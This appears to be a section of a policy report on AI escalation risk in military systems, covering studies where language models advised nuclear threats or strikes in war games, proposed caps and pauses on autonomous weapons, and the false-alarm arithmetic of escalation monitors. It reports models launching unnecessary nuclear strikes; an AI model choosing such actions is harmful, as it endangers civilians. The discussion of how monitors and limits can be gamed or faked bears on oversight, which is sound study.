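Two larger studies from August 2026 found that smaller changes also matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Most of these were threats, and the highest rate of actual use was 1.9%, for Gemini. The researchers asked every question five times, reshuffling the options, and all five answers agreed on only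 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in different languages. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. In one scenario, the country was already certain to win, so a strike was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the 30 English runs of that scenario and in none of the 30 Japanese runs. Five models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

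A follow-up test may be more troubling for anyone writing test procedures, because a seemingly minor instruction more than doubled the rate of nuclear launches. Telling Sonnet to do all its analysis in English, the language of the prompt, raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When it was given the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. The scenario was deliberately extreme, though, since launching guaranteed victory and the prompt did not mention civilians.

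### What these games show about fielded systems

Critics have good reasons to distrust the headlines. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games, but argue that such games show how language models behave, not how people fight wars. They also find the models' behaviour unsurprising, because published writing on nuclear strategy deals far more with threats and resolve than with accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also treats the results as a limited guide to real escalation.

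The first criticism matters less to an inspector, because the language model is what needs inspecting. The games are a poor substitute for human war games such as Proud Prophet, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), Proud Prophet helped turn US policy away from the idea that anyone could control nuclear escalation.

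A more fundamental criticism is that the escalation might come from the way researchers set up the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis in which AI played two nuclear powers. The two sides found ways out of the crisis, even after the researchers gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson acknowledge that three set-ups, with a few runs of each, are too few to show whether the set-up caused the escalation. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

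One proposed test is a few hundred runs with one fixed version of one model, varying only the goals and the menu of actions. An armed force could do this cheaply before adopting a planning agent. If goals turn out to cause the escalation, that would offer little reassurance, because a military planning agent always has a goal.

More runs can't correct a model's bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. Nobody has a representative sample of nuclear crises either, so a launch rate of 20% in a game can't be used as a forecast for a fielded system. The models in these studies are no longer the newest, and their successors may behave differently. A chatbot playing a president also does a very different job from a target recogniser or an agent that schedules fuel deliveries.

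Games can still show that a dangerous behaviour exists and whether an update made it more common. Fujimoto and Benz think current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models in military use will reliably keep such risks low, and nothing in these studies contradicts that view.

### Measurable stand-ins for escalation

Nobody can measure an opponent's reaction in advance, but designers can limit things that tend to accompany escalation. RAND lists several that are easy to count, including the frequency of attacks, the number and types of targets, the types of weapons and the boundaries of the fighting. A contractor could build limits on these into a weapon even though the Pentagon dropped the word "escalatory" from its principle.

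| Limit | What the system has to know | Escalation that would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engagements | Attacks so far | One attack on a holy site |
| Rate of fire | Attacks in the past hour | A slow campaign that adds up |
| Target types | What the target is | An attack on something the recogniser mislabels |
| Area | Its own position and the target's | A strike on a sensitive site inside the area |
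| First use of a weapon, target type or area | What the force has already done in this conflict | More of the same |
| Pause until a person renews permission | Time or attacks since the last renewal | Anything that a hurried officer approves |

The first-use limit deserves more attention. A rule that sent every first use to a senior officer would have flagged the use of Tomahawk missiles in Bosnia, even if nobody knew how the Serbs would see it. It would also have flagged NATO's move from attacking air defences in eastern Bosnia to attacking them in the west, which the Serbs also saw as escalation. The officer might have approved both, but would at least have had a reason to ask how the Serbs would interpret them.

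The rule would miss gradual escalation. In the Second World War, US submarines went from sinking few Japanese merchant ships to destroying Japan's economy, and RAND finds no single step that changed the terms of the conflict. A cap on total attacks could catch a campaign like that, so the two kinds of limit work better together.

A compulsory pause puts a person back into a fast exchange. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists the "sidestepping of human firebreaks" among the risks of AI, and a pause restores one of those firebreaks. The two drones over the strait could have stopped approaching each other after ten moves until officers on each side renewed permission. At that point they would have been closing at about 5 metres a second instead of 20.

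Testers can check most of these limits, though the one on target types still depends on the learned recogniser.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

Financial markets already use stand-ins of this kind. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. A five-second pause in one important futures market helped end the fall. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares, and later replaced them with limits on how far a price can move within a few minutes. They also tightened the older rules for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the day.

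A circuit breaker can halt trading without anyone knowing why prices are falling, and a cap on attacks can likewise take effect without anyone knowing what the enemy thinks. The five-second pause also suggests that even a very short break can interrupt a loop between machines.

Circuit breakers in financial markets are fair because an exchange stops buyers and sellers together. In war, no authority can halt both armies, so one may pause while the other keeps fighting.

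Limits can also speed up the activity they are meant to slow. China introduced stock market circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had twice ended trading early. Many observers thought that traders had rushed to sell before the halt. A commander whose drones are about to reach their cap on attacks has a similar reason to use the remaining ones quickly.

### 720 false alarms for each real one

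Designers could go further and build a monitor that looks for signs of escalation and shuts the weapon down. The trouble is that real cases are rare. Suppose that an army has 1,000 systems, that a monitor checks each of them every hour, and that 0.1% of the checks give a false alarm. The number of wrongful shutdowns is then

$$1{,}000 \times 24 \times 0.001 = 24 \text{ a day}.$$

If one real case occurs each month, and the monitor always catches it, the army gets about 720 false alarms for each true one.

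| False alarms per check | Wrongful shutdowns | False alarms for each real case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 a day | 720 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 a day | 72 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every four days | 7 |
| 1 in 720,000 | 1 a month | 1 |

To show a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 720,000, testers would need about 2.2 million checks without a false alarm. The army's own systems would run that many checks in 90 days of peacetime patrols. But everyone behaves unusually in a crisis, so a rate measured on quiet patrols may not hold then.

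Showing that the monitor catches real cases would be much harder. To be confident that it misses fewer than one in ten, testers would need about 30 real cases without a miss. At one crisis a month, collecting them would take two and a half years, and people would still have to agree afterwards on which cases were real.

The response to an alarm matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. With 720 false alarms for every real one, shutting a system down after an alarm makes sense only if missing a real case would do more than 720 times as much harm as a wrongful shutdown. That may be true for a drone on a quiet patrol near a nuclear power, but probably not for a battery defending a city.

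Having a person review each alarm takes relatively little time. If each review takes five minutes, 24 alarms a day would take two hours. But a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

Dismissing an alarm is sometimes right. The World Economic Forum (2018) recounts that just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on the screen of Stanislav Petrov, an officer watching for American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it to be a false alarm. A system that responded automatically would have acted on the alarm without that judgement.

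People who receive missile warnings may now find it harder to judge whether to trust them. According to Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, a warning of a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula would now probably pass through automated processing, the merging of data from several sensors, and a command network before it reached a person. Each layer speeds up the warning but gives an attacker another place to interfere. An enemy who learned which signs trigger a shutdown could also fake them and stop many systems at once.

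### Shutting down in the middle of an attack

The most serious objection to all these limits is that they may disarm a force when it most needs to fight. If a ship's air-defence system can make ten engagements an hour and 30 missiles arrive, it will stop firing after the first ten. An enemy who knows about the cap can use it up by sending ten cheap decoys first.

One alternative to switching the system off is to give it a degraded mode. After reaching a limit, it could keep intercepting missiles aimed at the ship but lose the ability to attack the base that launched them. Interception carries less risk of escalation because it destroys a missile rather than the people who fired it. But some risk remains. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 thought they were defending themselves against a missile.

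Designers could also return control to a person, which works when there is time. If the 30 missiles arrive over two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds for each, the operator can deal with only 12. The same operator could spend ten minutes deciding whether to strike the base. Human renewal therefore suits attacks on the enemy's territory better than last-second defence, and a specification can treat the two separately.

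Agreements between opponents could make restraint less dangerous for both. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution on the uncrewed vessels and aircraft that the United States and China plan to send into the Pacific. The game led to a call for Washington to lead on rules of the road to prevent collisions. Fujimoto and Benz note that it may be too early for treaties limiting military AI. They also discuss confidence-building measures, in which countries share information about what they are developing.

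Being open about limits can be risky. RAND warned in 2008 that measures to prevent inadvertent escalation can reveal a reluctance to fight and so encourage an opponent to escalate deliberately. Something like this happened to GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games, where rival models came to predict its restraint and it lost all four games against them. A force could publish how its drones behave near foreign aircraft but keep its engagement caps secret. This would reassure an opponent about encounters on patrol without revealing when the force will run out of permitted shots.

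Opponents also have to be able to check that an agreement is being kept. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no outsider can confirm this by looking at a missile. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish two Russian types that looked identical from the outside, only one of which the treaty banned, and they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no equivalent measurement for AI. Inspectors checking a limit written in software would have to examine the software and trust that nobody changed it after they left. A rule that drones must stay 500 metres apart is much easier to check, because each side can use its own radar.
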